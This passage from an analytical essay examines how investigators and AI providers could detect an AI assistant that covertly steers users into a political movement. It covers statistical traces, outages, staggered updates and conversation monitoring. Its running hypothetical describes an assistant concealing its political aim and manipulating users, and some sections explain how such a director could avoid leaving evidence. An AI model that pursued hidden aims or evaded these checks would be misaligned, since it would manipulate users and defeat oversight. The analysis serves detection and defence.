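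Most of this is projection, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms they describe are conditional. There is some experimental evidence that AI agents can coordinate. In the simulation reported in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents promoting a political candidate and a shared hashtag reproduced the main ways real influence campaigns coordinate, without human intervention. But the simulation didn't include the people the agents would have needed to persuade.

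Operators have since tried something similar on real platforms. In September 2026, a New York Times investigation traced networks of AI-run accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms, according to a summary by The Jerusalem Post (2026). The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Their agents opened accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles and posted about politics. US officials said this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

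One of the firms, IntelEye, allegedly ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denied that it runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research. He said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the firm bought had worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful. Sellek has a reason to play down the project, but the 90% failure rate he reported suggests that usable accounts were hard to get.

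There is little evidence that such accounts win followers. Schroeder and colleagues point out that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of what the Internet Research Agency posted in 2016, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They expect AI to overcome some of the limits of human staff. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, leaves open whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion.

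Because these accounts are fake, platforms' existing rules and detection methods apply to them. The cryptocurrency botnet described earlier was exposed because its accounts amplified one another. An operator could avoid that, but would still need many accounts to start many conversations, and each account creates login records. AI providers may also catch operators who use their services. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026) describes two campaigns that the company disrupted. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid this scrutiny.

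An AI posing as a person may also lose much of its persuasive advantage. People expect long, instant replies from an assistant, but would soon suspect a stranger who sent them. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the unrestricted AI wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered in under a second. When they held it to the length and speed of elite human debaters, about 55 words every 92 seconds, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

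Platforms may have the best chance of catching a swarm of fake accounts while it is recruiting. Once the recruits are acting on their own, the operator can abandon the fake accounts, and a search of current activity will find only real people. A platform that identified the accounts while they were active, or kept records of them, could see whom they had approached, but it couldn't assume that everyone who replied had joined because of them.

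### Followers who recruit others

An AI doesn't need to talk to every member of a movement if members recruit their friends. Suppose each member recruits an average of *r* others, and *r* is less than 1. Each person the AI persuades then leads to an average of 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), members, including that person. If *r* is 0.5, the AI needs to persuade 5,000 people to build a movement of 10,000. If *r* is 0.9, it needs to persuade 1,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the movement keeps growing until it runs short of people willing to join.

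The experiments described above don't measure *r* for people persuaded by a chatbot. It could be substantial. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than friends. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that an AI's influence could spread by social contagion beyond the people it contacts directly. But someone who was only just willing to sign a petition may not be a keen recruiter.

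A platform would find it very hard to recognize this form of growth as orchestrated, since grassroots movements normally spread through friends persuading friends. But it also weakens the AI's control over the movement. When *r* is 0.9, nine in ten members have never discussed the cause with the AI and respond mainly to one another. The AI could reach them with a new instruction only through the members it still talks to, who might ignore it or change it before passing it on. At some point, the movement becomes a genuine grassroots movement, even though an AI started it.

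### Groups that formed around chatbots

Some groups have already formed around chatbots, and they give a rough idea of how influence can look without an obvious human organizer. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, collects posts by people whose chatbots, often OpenAI's GPT-4o, had adopted mystical personas that kept returning to the image of a spiral. Some of these users set up forums and websites or campaigned for AI rights. Others posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez reports that the chatbots encouraged much of this.

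The similarities among these users suggest a common source, since many were talking to the same model, but they don't establish that anyone or anything was directing them all. Separate conversations with one model can produce similar personas and requests without coordination. A chatbot may have directed an individual user by suggesting a project and then the next step in it, but that is different from steering all the users together. The posts also can't be used to estimate how often people act on a chatbot's suggestions, because people who ignored the suggestions had little reason to post.

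The campaign to keep GPT-4o was more successful, but it provides weaker evidence that an AI directed its supporters. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew the older model from ChatGPT, many users protested, some under the hashtag #keep4o. The company restored access for paying subscribers within days. The protest helped keep the model available, and the model's warm manner had helped create the attachment behind the protest. But users also had an obvious reason to complain, because they had lost a product they liked. The model was largely unavailable to them when the protest began, so it had little opportunity to organize one.

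A small AI-rights group comes closer to being directed by an AI. The Guardian reported in August 2025 on the United Foundation of AI Rights, which a Texas businessman, Michael Samadi, co-founded with a ChatGPT persona named Maya. In their conversations, the chatbot appeared to choose the group's name and encourage him to create it. Proposing an organization goes further than supplying an opinion, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may propose what the user already seems to want. The group also advertised the AI's role, whereas the assistant in the running example conceals its aim.

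The evidence that a chatbot was directing a group would be stronger if the group changed course when the chatbot's requests changed, for instance if many separate users dropped one campaign for another. No such change is known in any of these cases. These cases became public because the participants were proud of their conversations and posted them. Followers who saw nothing remarkable in their conversations would have no reason to post them.

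## What traces a hidden common source would leave

If one source directs a group, the group's actions must depend statistically on the source's choices. This follows from the definition of central direction, and it holds no matter how sincere the followers are or how much their posts differ.

Let D be the source's choice in a given week, such as a petition or a boycott, and A be what the group then does. Direction means that a different D would change how likely the group is to take each of its possible actions. An observer who watched the source make many choices, for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects the group, would therefore find a correlation between D and A.

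### Why dependence does not guarantee detection

In the running example, the assistant's choices appear only in private conversations. An observer who can't read those conversations sees a movement that circulates petitions in some weeks and organizes boycotts in others, as many genuine movements do.

Even an observer who knew the assistant's choices might need a lot of data to detect their effect. Suppose the assistant randomly picks a petition or a boycott each week, and petitions make up an average of 60% of the group's activity in petition weeks and 50% in boycott weeks. Suppose also that news and chance make this share vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The observer would need about 36 weeks of each kind, or about 17 months in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and the movement may be over by then. If the assistant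 could move the share by 40 points, a few weeks of each kind would be enough.

The correlation can also disappear while the source is still directing the movement. If the source always asks for the same thing, an observer has no variation to compare. An assistant that pushes harder whenever enthusiasm drops may keep the movement's activity constant, so that it doesn't correlate with anything. Similarly, a good thermostat keeps a room at one temperature however much heat the boiler has to supply.

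### A movement started once and left alone

If the assistant persuades 10,000 people in March and never mentions the cause again, its only choice that matters is whether to start. An observer can then make only one before-and-after comparison, and anything else that happened in March could also explain the change. What the members do later depends on news and on one another, so the assistant is their common source but does not direct them.

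Evidence of a hidden common source also weakens over time, as recruits bring in friends and forget what first moved them. But the AI's influence weakens too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that most of a single conversation's effect fades within months, so a movement still growing after a year probably has something else driving it. A director who wants lasting control has to keep making choices, and each one gives observers another chance to detect that the movement depends on the director.

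### People who act without visible exposure

When someone posts about a cause that nobody they follow has mentioned, the idea must have reached them some other way. *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks* (Myers, Zhu and Leskovec, 2012) used a statistical model to estimate how often this happens. The study tracked 18,186 web links, each posted by at least 50 users, through every tweet from January 2011, about 3 billion tweets.

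The model separates seeing a link from posting it. Users may see a link because someone they follow has posted it (an internal exposure) or because they come across it anywhere else, such as on a news site (an external exposure). Each exposure gives them another chance to post the link themselves. For the x-th exposure, that chance is:

η(x) = (ρ₁/ρ₂) × x × exp(1 − x/ρ₂)

Here ρ₂ is the number of exposures at which the chance of posting peaks, and ρ₁ is the chance at that peak. For news stories, the averages were about 3.2 exposures and 0.13%. After the peak, the chance falls as people tire of the story. The probability that a user has posted the link after n exposures is 1 − (1 − η(1))(1 − η(2)) … (1 − η(n)), where η(k) is the chance of posting at the kth exposure.

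Myers and colleagues knew who followed whom and when each user posted, so they could estimate everyone's internal exposures. They then looked for the amount of external exposure at each time that best accounted for the posting that internal exposure didn't explain. They also didn't know the exposure curve, so they alternated between estimating the curve and the external exposure until both stopped changing.

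The method worked well on a case with a known answer. In January 2011 a gunman in Tucson, Arizona, wounded congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords and killed six people. The model's estimate of external exposure to links about Giffords jumped within ten hours of each of four developments in the story, although the researchers had given it no information about the news.

Across all the links, 29% of exposures came from outside Twitter. The figure was 47% for political news, though this rests on only 25 links, and 18% for entertainment. A large external share is therefore ordinary in a surge of political activity, and was long before ChatGPT existed. The estimate also doesn't identify the outside source, so a hidden assistant and a popular television program could produce the same number.

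A common source can also be mistaken for spread from person to person. Myers and colleagues simulated a process that picked Twitter users at random, with no spread between them. Once it had picked 10% of users, about 30% of those picked appeared to have caught the idea from someone they followed. This happens because adopters soon turn up in most people's circles. When one person in ten has adopted an idea, someone who follows seven randomly chosen accounts has a 52% chance of following at least one adopter. People persuaded by an assistant would look even more like friends persuading friends, because sympathizers tend to know one another.

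The model also assumes that the outside source is equally likely to reach each person at any given moment. That approximation is reasonable for television but poor for an assistant that discusses a cause only with people who bring it up. The model would probably attribute some of that assistant's recruits to their friends' influence.

Piškorec, Šmuc and Šikic (2018), in *Disentangling sources of influence in online social networks*, checked estimates of this kind against other evidence. They ran three online surveys before votes in Croatia, with about 22,000 registrations in total, and recorded which participants were Facebook friends. In two of the surveys, they also recorded the link that brought each person to the site. A link from within Facebook suggested a friend's influence, and a link from another website suggested outside influence.

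In the simplest version of their model, each friend who has already joined has the same probability p of bringing a person in during a given period. If the number of such friends is a, the probability that at least one of them brings the person in is 1 − (1 − p)^a. With p at 2% and five friends, that is about 10%. If outside sources alone would bring the person in with a probability of 5%, the combined probability is about 14%. The researchers fitted these probabilities to a single surge, whereas many earlier methods need several, and report that the results agreed with the referral links.

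A petition site could use its own referral records in the same way, but these show how people reached the page, not why they cared about the petition. Someone persuaded by an assistant may well sign through a link that a friend posted.

### Arguments and errors in common

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared truths. Fifty people who have never met could all state the population of France correctly after looking it up in different places, but if they all cite the same nonexistent report, they probably got it from the same source.

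Persuasive chatbots have made many inaccurate claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all combinations was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combination, compared with about one on average.

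Followers would have little reason to correct the source's errors before repeating its claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

A director could avoid this trace, however, because the errors don't seem to be what persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that telling one model to use fabricated information raised the share of its claims that were inaccurate by 2.5 percentage points but made it no more persuasive. In the later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. An assistant used to prompt action may also rely less on facts, which were the least effective way of getting people to sign petitions. If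 it makes a different mistake in each conversation, the mistakes won't link followers to a common source.

Shared errors also have innocent explanations. A newspaper may have printed the wrong figure, or an assistant that isn't orchestrating anything may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Investigators can search for the figure in material published before the surge, then ask several assistants for it. If only one gives the wrong figure, they have probably found the source, but the error may still be an ordinary defect. They have to work quickly, because an assistant that searches the web may pick up the figure from the followers' posts.

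### Changes of line and joint action

A group whose members all switch from petitions to a boycott in the same week looks directed, but a scandal or a leader's speech could also cause the switch. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, point out that viral trends and memes regularly lead people to act in sync without any coordination.

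People may also move together because they watch the same few people. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri, 2026) studied 1.24 million tweets about scientific papers on Covid-19 and found 306 accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same posts within half an hour of one another. About 96% of these accounts opposed the scientific consensus, compared with 29% of the others. The 306 accounts heavily promoted a small number of contrarian experts with medical or research credentials. The researchers found no evidence of automation. If those experts changed their minds, their followers might all do the same within a day, but anyone could look up what the experts had said.

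A sudden change is better evidence of hidden direction when no public event prompted it and the people who changed don't follow one another or the same leaders. Even then, one event can precede another without causing it. Efstratiou and colleagues found that news outlets usually covered a paper after influential Twitter accounts had highlighted it, but they warn against concluding that the tweets caused the coverage. Something else may have prompted both.

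An AI that gives each person different reasons, in different words, leaves fewer shared arguments for an observer to find. Joint action limits this variation, because people need a shared signal for where and when to gather. If 300 people each picked an evening at random from the next 30, only about ten would turn up on any given evening.

Crowds usually gather in response to a public signal, such as a poster, an anniversary or a scheduled vote, and then they need no hidden explanation. If nobody can find such a signal, and people who don't know one another say that their AI assistant suggested gathering that evening, investigators have good evidence of a common source. Actions that need no date, such as signing petitions, writing to legislators and posting about a cause, don't leave this trace.

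### Recruitment that follows one assistant

Grassroots movements usually spread through friendships. In the running example, activists would instead be unusually common among the users of one assistant. Suppose the cause has another 100,000 sympathizers who never use the assistant, and 5,000 of them are active. Then 15% of sympathizers who use the assistant are active, compared with 5% of those who don't. A survey would find that 75% of activists use it, while only half of all sympathizers do.

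This comparison requires enough sympathizers who don't use the assistant. OpenAI has reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, according to ICTbusiness's *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. A survey would find many users of such a popular assistant in almost any movement, and the nonusers might be older or less active online, which would make them a poor comparison group.

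The larger difficulty is that people choose what to discuss with an assistant. Someone already drifting toward activism is more likely to ask about the cause, so activists would report more conversations about it even if those conversations had no effect on them.

### Why likeness and influence are hard to separate

Research on friends has long faced the same problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain it with a question parents ask children: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. Or they might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills might lead both to jump off bridges. Or both might jump because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 and it is collapsing.

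Homophily, as in the roller-coaster case, can produce exactly the same pattern as influence. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey likes thrills. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence that Ian likes thrills, and so that Ian will jump. Suppose half of all people are thrill-seekers, who have a 30% chance of jumping, while everyone else has a 10% chance, and friends are always of the same type. Ian then has a 25% chance of jumping if Joey has jumped and about a 19% chance if Joey hasn't, even if Ian never learns what Joey did. Real influence could produce the same two numbers, so an observer who sees only friendships and jumps can't tell whether homophily or influence is the cause.

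Shalizi and Thomas prove that this holds in general when an unmeasured trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Researchers have to measure everything about the trait that affects behavior, or everything that affects friendship, or make strong assumptions. One careful study of how an online service spread matched users on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas note that an unmeasured one could still account for part of the apparent influence.

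Shalizi and Thomas also reject a test for influence that relies on one-sided friendships. When someone names a friend who doesn't name them back, influence should run more strongly from the friend to the person who named them. Researchers had treated this asymmetry as a sign of real influence, but Shalizi and Thomas found that it could appear in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody.

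In the running example, the unmeasured trait is commitment to the cause. It affects whom people befriend, whether they raise the subject with an assistant, and whether they become active. If a group of active friends all use one assistant, an observer can't tell whether they became active because of each other, the assistant or their existing commitment. Better evidence requires a change in people's access to the assistant that is unrelated to their commitment.

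### Outages

An unexpected outage of an AI assistant can help show whether a movement's activity depends on that assistant, because the timing is unrelated to users' views. On December 2, 2025, for example, users filed roughly 68,000 reports of trouble with ChatGPT, according to ICTbusiness. If a movement's activity fell during such an outage among ChatGPT users but not among users of other assistants, existing commitment to the cause would be a poor explanation for the difference.

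Economists have already used outages in this way. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 full outages that overlapped with US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During outages, the number of trades by individual investors fell by 6.3% and their volume by 5.6%. An earlier study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao covered eight outages in 2023 that lasted between 18 minutes and four hours. Two articles from their university, SMU in Singapore, give different figures for the fall in trading. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) puts it at roughly 10%, and the other article at roughly 6%.

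An outage would probably reveal less about activism than about trading. The fall in trading that Chong describes became marked only about half an hour after an outage began, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to analyze news rather than to place orders. Activists need an assistant even less at the moment they act, because someone it persuaded on Monday can still attend a meeting on Thursday if the assistant is down.

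The number of posts would also be small. If the 15,000 active people in the running example each posted once a week, they would produce about 180 posts in a two-hour outage. A 10% fall would remove 18 posts, but such a total often varies by 13 through chance alone. Investigators could pool many outages, as He did, but real posts come in bursts, so their totals vary more than in this calculation.

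A fall in activity during an outage also has an innocent explanation. Followers who use assistants to polish their posts would post less, even if they had joined the cause years ago. Investigators could look separately at actions that need no writing, such as signing a petition.

Longer interruptions would be more useful. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) uses a national ban on ChatGPT to compare affected users of the code-sharing site GitHub with users in other countries. It also repeats the comparison for a week in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to check that the method doesn't show an effect where none exists. But a ban affects the whole country and may itself become a political issue, so this test would work less well for protesters than for programmers.

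Researchers can also create an interruption. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States were paid to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. A similar experiment with a cause's sympathizers could test whether those who went without an assistant for longer did less for the cause. But an increase in social interaction could hide some of the loss of the assistant's influence, because people who see more of their friends may also go to more meetings.

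### Updates

An outage can show that a movement depends on the assistant being available. An update that changes the assistant's behavior is a better test of whether the assistant directs the movement, meaning that the movement depends on what the assistant chooses. The best test is an update that reaches some users before others.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool that the petition site Change.org added in 2023, which drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Australia from the change over the same period in the countries that had the tool. If the average petition grew by 60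 words in the other three countries and by 5 words in Australia, the estimated effect would be 55 words. Anything that affects all four countries equally, such as world news, cancels out.

The tool raised the median length of petitions from 110 to 164 words and made "implement" and "establish" more common in titles, where the usual verbs had been "stop" and "let". It also made petitions more alike, raising their average similarity by 23%. The petitions did not attract more comments or signatures.

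The same design could test for direction. Suppose an assistant's Canadian users switch from petitions to boycotts in the week they receive an update, and its Australian users do the same eleven weeks later, when the update reaches them. News and friendship would be unlikely to produce that delay by chance, so it would be among the most convincing evidence available to outsiders.

Outsiders would still need to know when each group got the update. Corpus and colleagues confirmed the launch dates with Change.org staff, but left out a 26-week trial period because they couldn't tell which users had the tool. An update may also change many things at once, and users sometimes react to the update itself, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

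### A common source without a common purpose

Even a successful update test wouldn't show that anyone meant to steer the movement. The people who used Change.org's tool wanted different things, from neighborhood changes to action on global issues, and nobody was directing them. Their petitions became more alike because the same model, working from the same hidden instructions, had drafted more than half of them.

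The stock market study suggests that a shared assistant can make people's actions more alike, as well as their words. Across the market, a single common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in share price movements at ordinary times and 11.4% during outages, which suggests that stocks moved together more when ChatGPT was working. He's interpretation is that ChatGPT makes individual investors' beliefs more alike. The evidence is indirect, because prices reflect everyone's trades and He had no data on what any investor asked or traded. One direct measure, how far individual investors' orders leaned toward buying or selling, did not change significantly. But if He is right, ChatGPT made thousands of strangers trade more alike even though it was not designed to favor any particular shares.

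Many people now ask the same few models questions, so most movements will have common sources of this kind in their background. A model that happens to describe boycotts more warmly than petitions could tilt a whole campaign toward boycotts. If an update reversed the preference, the campaign might switch to petitions. The group's actions would then depend on the model's behavior, as the dependence principle requires, even though the model had no goal for the group.

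A purpose would be more likely to show in how the source's behavior changes with events. Suppose an assistant encourages petitions until a committee votes, switches to boycotts when the vote goes badly, and stops raising the subject once the bill passes. There is no reason to expect a quirk of training to produce changes that follow the bill's progress. But an investigator would need to compare many conversations over several months to see this pattern, and those conversations are private.

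### What a flag would be worth

None of these traces is conclusive, so any practical test would combine several and would sometimes be wrong. How much its errors matter depends on the base rate, the share of examined movements that are orchestrated. Ng and Iamnitchi (2023), in *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media*, call the search for coordinated campaigns a "needle in the haystack" problem because they are relatively rare. Movements with a hidden director and persuaded followers are presumably even rarer.

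Suppose a platform examines 10,000 surges of political activity, of which 10 are directed. Its test detects 80% of the directed surges and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are invented, but they are close to those Schoch and colleagues measured for hired campaigns. The test would probably do worse with persuaded followers, who leave fewer traces.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
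| Directed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not directed | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 108 | About 9,892 | 10,000 |

The test flags about 108 surges, and only 8 of them are directed. A flagged surge has a 7% chance of being directed, even though the test classifies about 99% of surges correctly. The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13. For half of the flagged surges to be directed, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,250 genuine surges.

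Nobody knows the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 surges were directed, the same test would flag 800 of those and 90 others, and almost 90% of its flags would be correct. If none were directed, it would flag about 100 surges, and all of those flags would be wrong. To tell these situations apart by counting flags, a platform would need to know the test's error rates very precisely.

A second, equally accurate test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Running it on the 108 flagged surges would then leave about six directed ones and one genuine one. But mistakes are often related. A close-knit group whose members share an assistant, a set of websites and a strong opinion might fail every test for the same reason.

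In *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, Axelrod and Paolillo (2025) looked for pairs of Twitter users whose retweets were unusually similar, and identified 2,275 users as candidates for coordination. More than half of them, 1,212, belonged to a cluster promoting Korean pop music, whose members were openly urging one another to vote for the band BTS in music awards. Many of these fans really were coordinating, so the method worked, but they were no threat to the elections. Axelrod and Paolillo could see this by reading the posts, whereas reading the posts of persuaded followers would only confirm that they supported their cause.

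A flag of this quality can justify a closer look, such as interviews with participants or a confidential question to an AI provider, but not removing a movement or naming it in public. A platform that suppressed all 108 flagged surges would silence 12 or 13 genuine movements for every directed one. Even the eight directed movements would include real people with sincere opinions. In the running example, a third of the active people would have been active without the assistant.

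A genuine movement would find it hard to disprove a claim that an AI had orchestrated it. It could publish its accounts and the minutes of its meetings, but these wouldn't show whether the assistants its members consulted had a hidden aim. Many members would truthfully say that they had discussed the cause with an AI. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots. An accusation of unwittingly following an AI would be harder to answer, because people can prove they are human more easily than they can prove where a conviction came from. A government or company facing protests could use that accusation to discredit the protesters.

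## Evidence held outside the social platforms

In the running example, the clearest evidence is in the 100,000 conversations in which one assistant kept nudging people to act for the same cause. The AI provider has these, at least until it deletes them, and each follower can usually reread their own. Investigators could learn more about how the movement started by comparing a few hundred of these conversations than by reading every post its members wrote.

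### How AI providers find influence operations

OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts, which led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. One operator had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. A subscriber to one of those channels would have had little reason to connect it with the others. Even with this evidence, OpenAI couldn't determine the role of a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences.

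The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were more careless, using ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". In one report, the operators described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet covered one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. OpenAI had to check such claims against other sources because the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

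The same campaign ran a fake research center and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Much of what the center published was their original research. They were employees rather than persuaded followers, but they too acted in good faith without knowing who was directing them. The evidence of Russian control came from the operators' side.

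Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic found seven of them through its own detection systems and investigations. The other two began with tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and one from OpenAI. The OpenAI tip led to a user in Kenya who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising the energy minister, and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots commentary. That instruction is very clear evidence of astroturfing, and social platforms would not have received it.

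Of the nine cases, the closest to the running example involved people working for media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin. They gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist so it could copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize that an AI was involved. The operators' accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but they all used the same AI agent and playbook. In this case a provider did discover an AI privately persuading real people, although the scheme still depended on a false identity.

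An AI provider also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can sometimes see one while its operators are still planning it, but not what happens after the material leaves Claude. Operators may also use several companies' models. In the cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2025, they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently for use with other models.

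### When the model itself has the aim

In all of these cases, a person was misusing a model, and the incriminating words were in that person's requests. In the running example, users make innocent requests, such as asking what a bill would do or how to write to a legislator. A system that looks for users asking for propaganda would find nothing. Any evidence is in the assistant's replies, and a single reply encouraging someone to sign a petition may be good advice.

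AI providers can study conversations in bulk. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software then groups similar answers, and a model labels each group. In one search, the system found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic, spread over many accounts. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed the accounts.

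The same approach could work on the running example if the provider asked about the assistant instead of the user, such as which political action the assistant encouraged. The cause would probably come up often enough to find. If one conversation in a thousand concerned it, a random sample of a million conversations would contain about 1,000 of them. Anthropic used a sample of that size to study Claude's most common uses.

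Those 1,000 conversations wouldn't settle the matter, since people who support a cause ask for more help with it than people who oppose it. For a cleaner test, the provider could send the assistant 1,000 messages from imaginary supporters of a bill and 1,000 from imaginary opponents, identical except for the side they take. If the assistant suggested taking action in 300 replies to supporters and 100 replies to opponents, chance would not plausibly explain the difference, even though each of the 300 replies would look like ordinary help. The provider would then have to find out why the assistant favored one side by comparing versions of the model and examining its instructions and training data, because a quirk of training could produce the same gap.

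Outsiders can run a version of this test, since anyone can open an account and ask questions. They can also ask followers to share their conversations, which are the only direct evidence available without a company's permission. If 1% of the 15,000 active people agreed, researchers would have conversations from about 150 people, enough to notice if the assistant had repeatedly raised the same petition without being asked. Volunteers might not be typical, and someone who feels accused of being a puppet is unlikely to volunteer.

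#### A study of Claude's effects on its users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a published search for a model's own influence. The researchers used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might be disempowering people, which they define as leading them to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated and acted on them in the real world.

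This work shows that a provider can look for harm in its model's replies as well as in users' requests. But the method would probably miss the running example. The followers already lean toward the cause, so signing a petition for it fits their values, and an assistant could encourage them without giving them any false beliefs. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyze only single transcripts, so they couldn't follow a person across conversations. They also rated each conversation for its potential effect on one user, whereas a hidden political aim would appear as a slant shared by many mild conversations.

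User complaints wouldn't fill the gap. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average.

### Providers that can't or won't look

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent. Clio also covers only conversations, so it can't show whether anyone later signed a petition or marched. Anthropic treats Clio's results as leads for staff to investigate and doesn't ban accounts automatically based on them.

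A bigger problem is that the provider may be the suspect. If the company gave the assistant its aim, the evidence is in the company's own records, which it can decline to search. A company acting in good faith may also miss evidence. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's automated filters often missed translations of sexually explicit content, which the company's rules forbid. Encouragement to sign a petition would be much harder to recognize as a problem.

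With models that anyone can download, there may be no independent provider. A small company could build a popular assistant on such a model and run it on its own machines. The model's developer would see none of the conversations, and only the company under suspicion would hold records of them.

### The privacy cost of searching political conversations

People tell AI assistants things they would not post on social media. EU data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, and a provider looking for a hidden political aim would have to search the private conversations in which people reveal them.

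Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and voting, grouped them with Clio, and had staff review the groups. Most of the groups were benign. The accounts Anthropic removed had mostly been producing ordinary campaign material, which its rules forbid.

The number of mistakes grows with the number of conversations checked. Suppose users have 100 million conversations with an assistant each week, and 5.75% are political, the share Anthropic found for US conversations with Claude. If an automated check wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of those, staff would still have 5,750 innocent political conversations to read every week. Real checks also make odd mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's automated filters had flagged requests for résumé advice and for the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful.

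Users would lose less privacy if the provider investigated only the assistant, because checking whether an assistant favors one cause doesn't require knowing who it was talking to. Anthropic says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that in research on overall usage, Clio extracts general patterns and omits private details. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes that protect individuals, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to particular accounts.

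Finding out which activists the assistant persuaded would require tracing them, which would produce a list of thousands of people sorted by political cause. Governments want such lists. Anthropic reports that an Iranian unit had Claude analyze hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Democracies have sought such lists too. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, because exposure would have deterred people from joining. A list of people whom an AI had supposedly led into activism could have the same effect, and could also insult the people on it by implying that their views were not their own.

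### Payments, organizers and leaks

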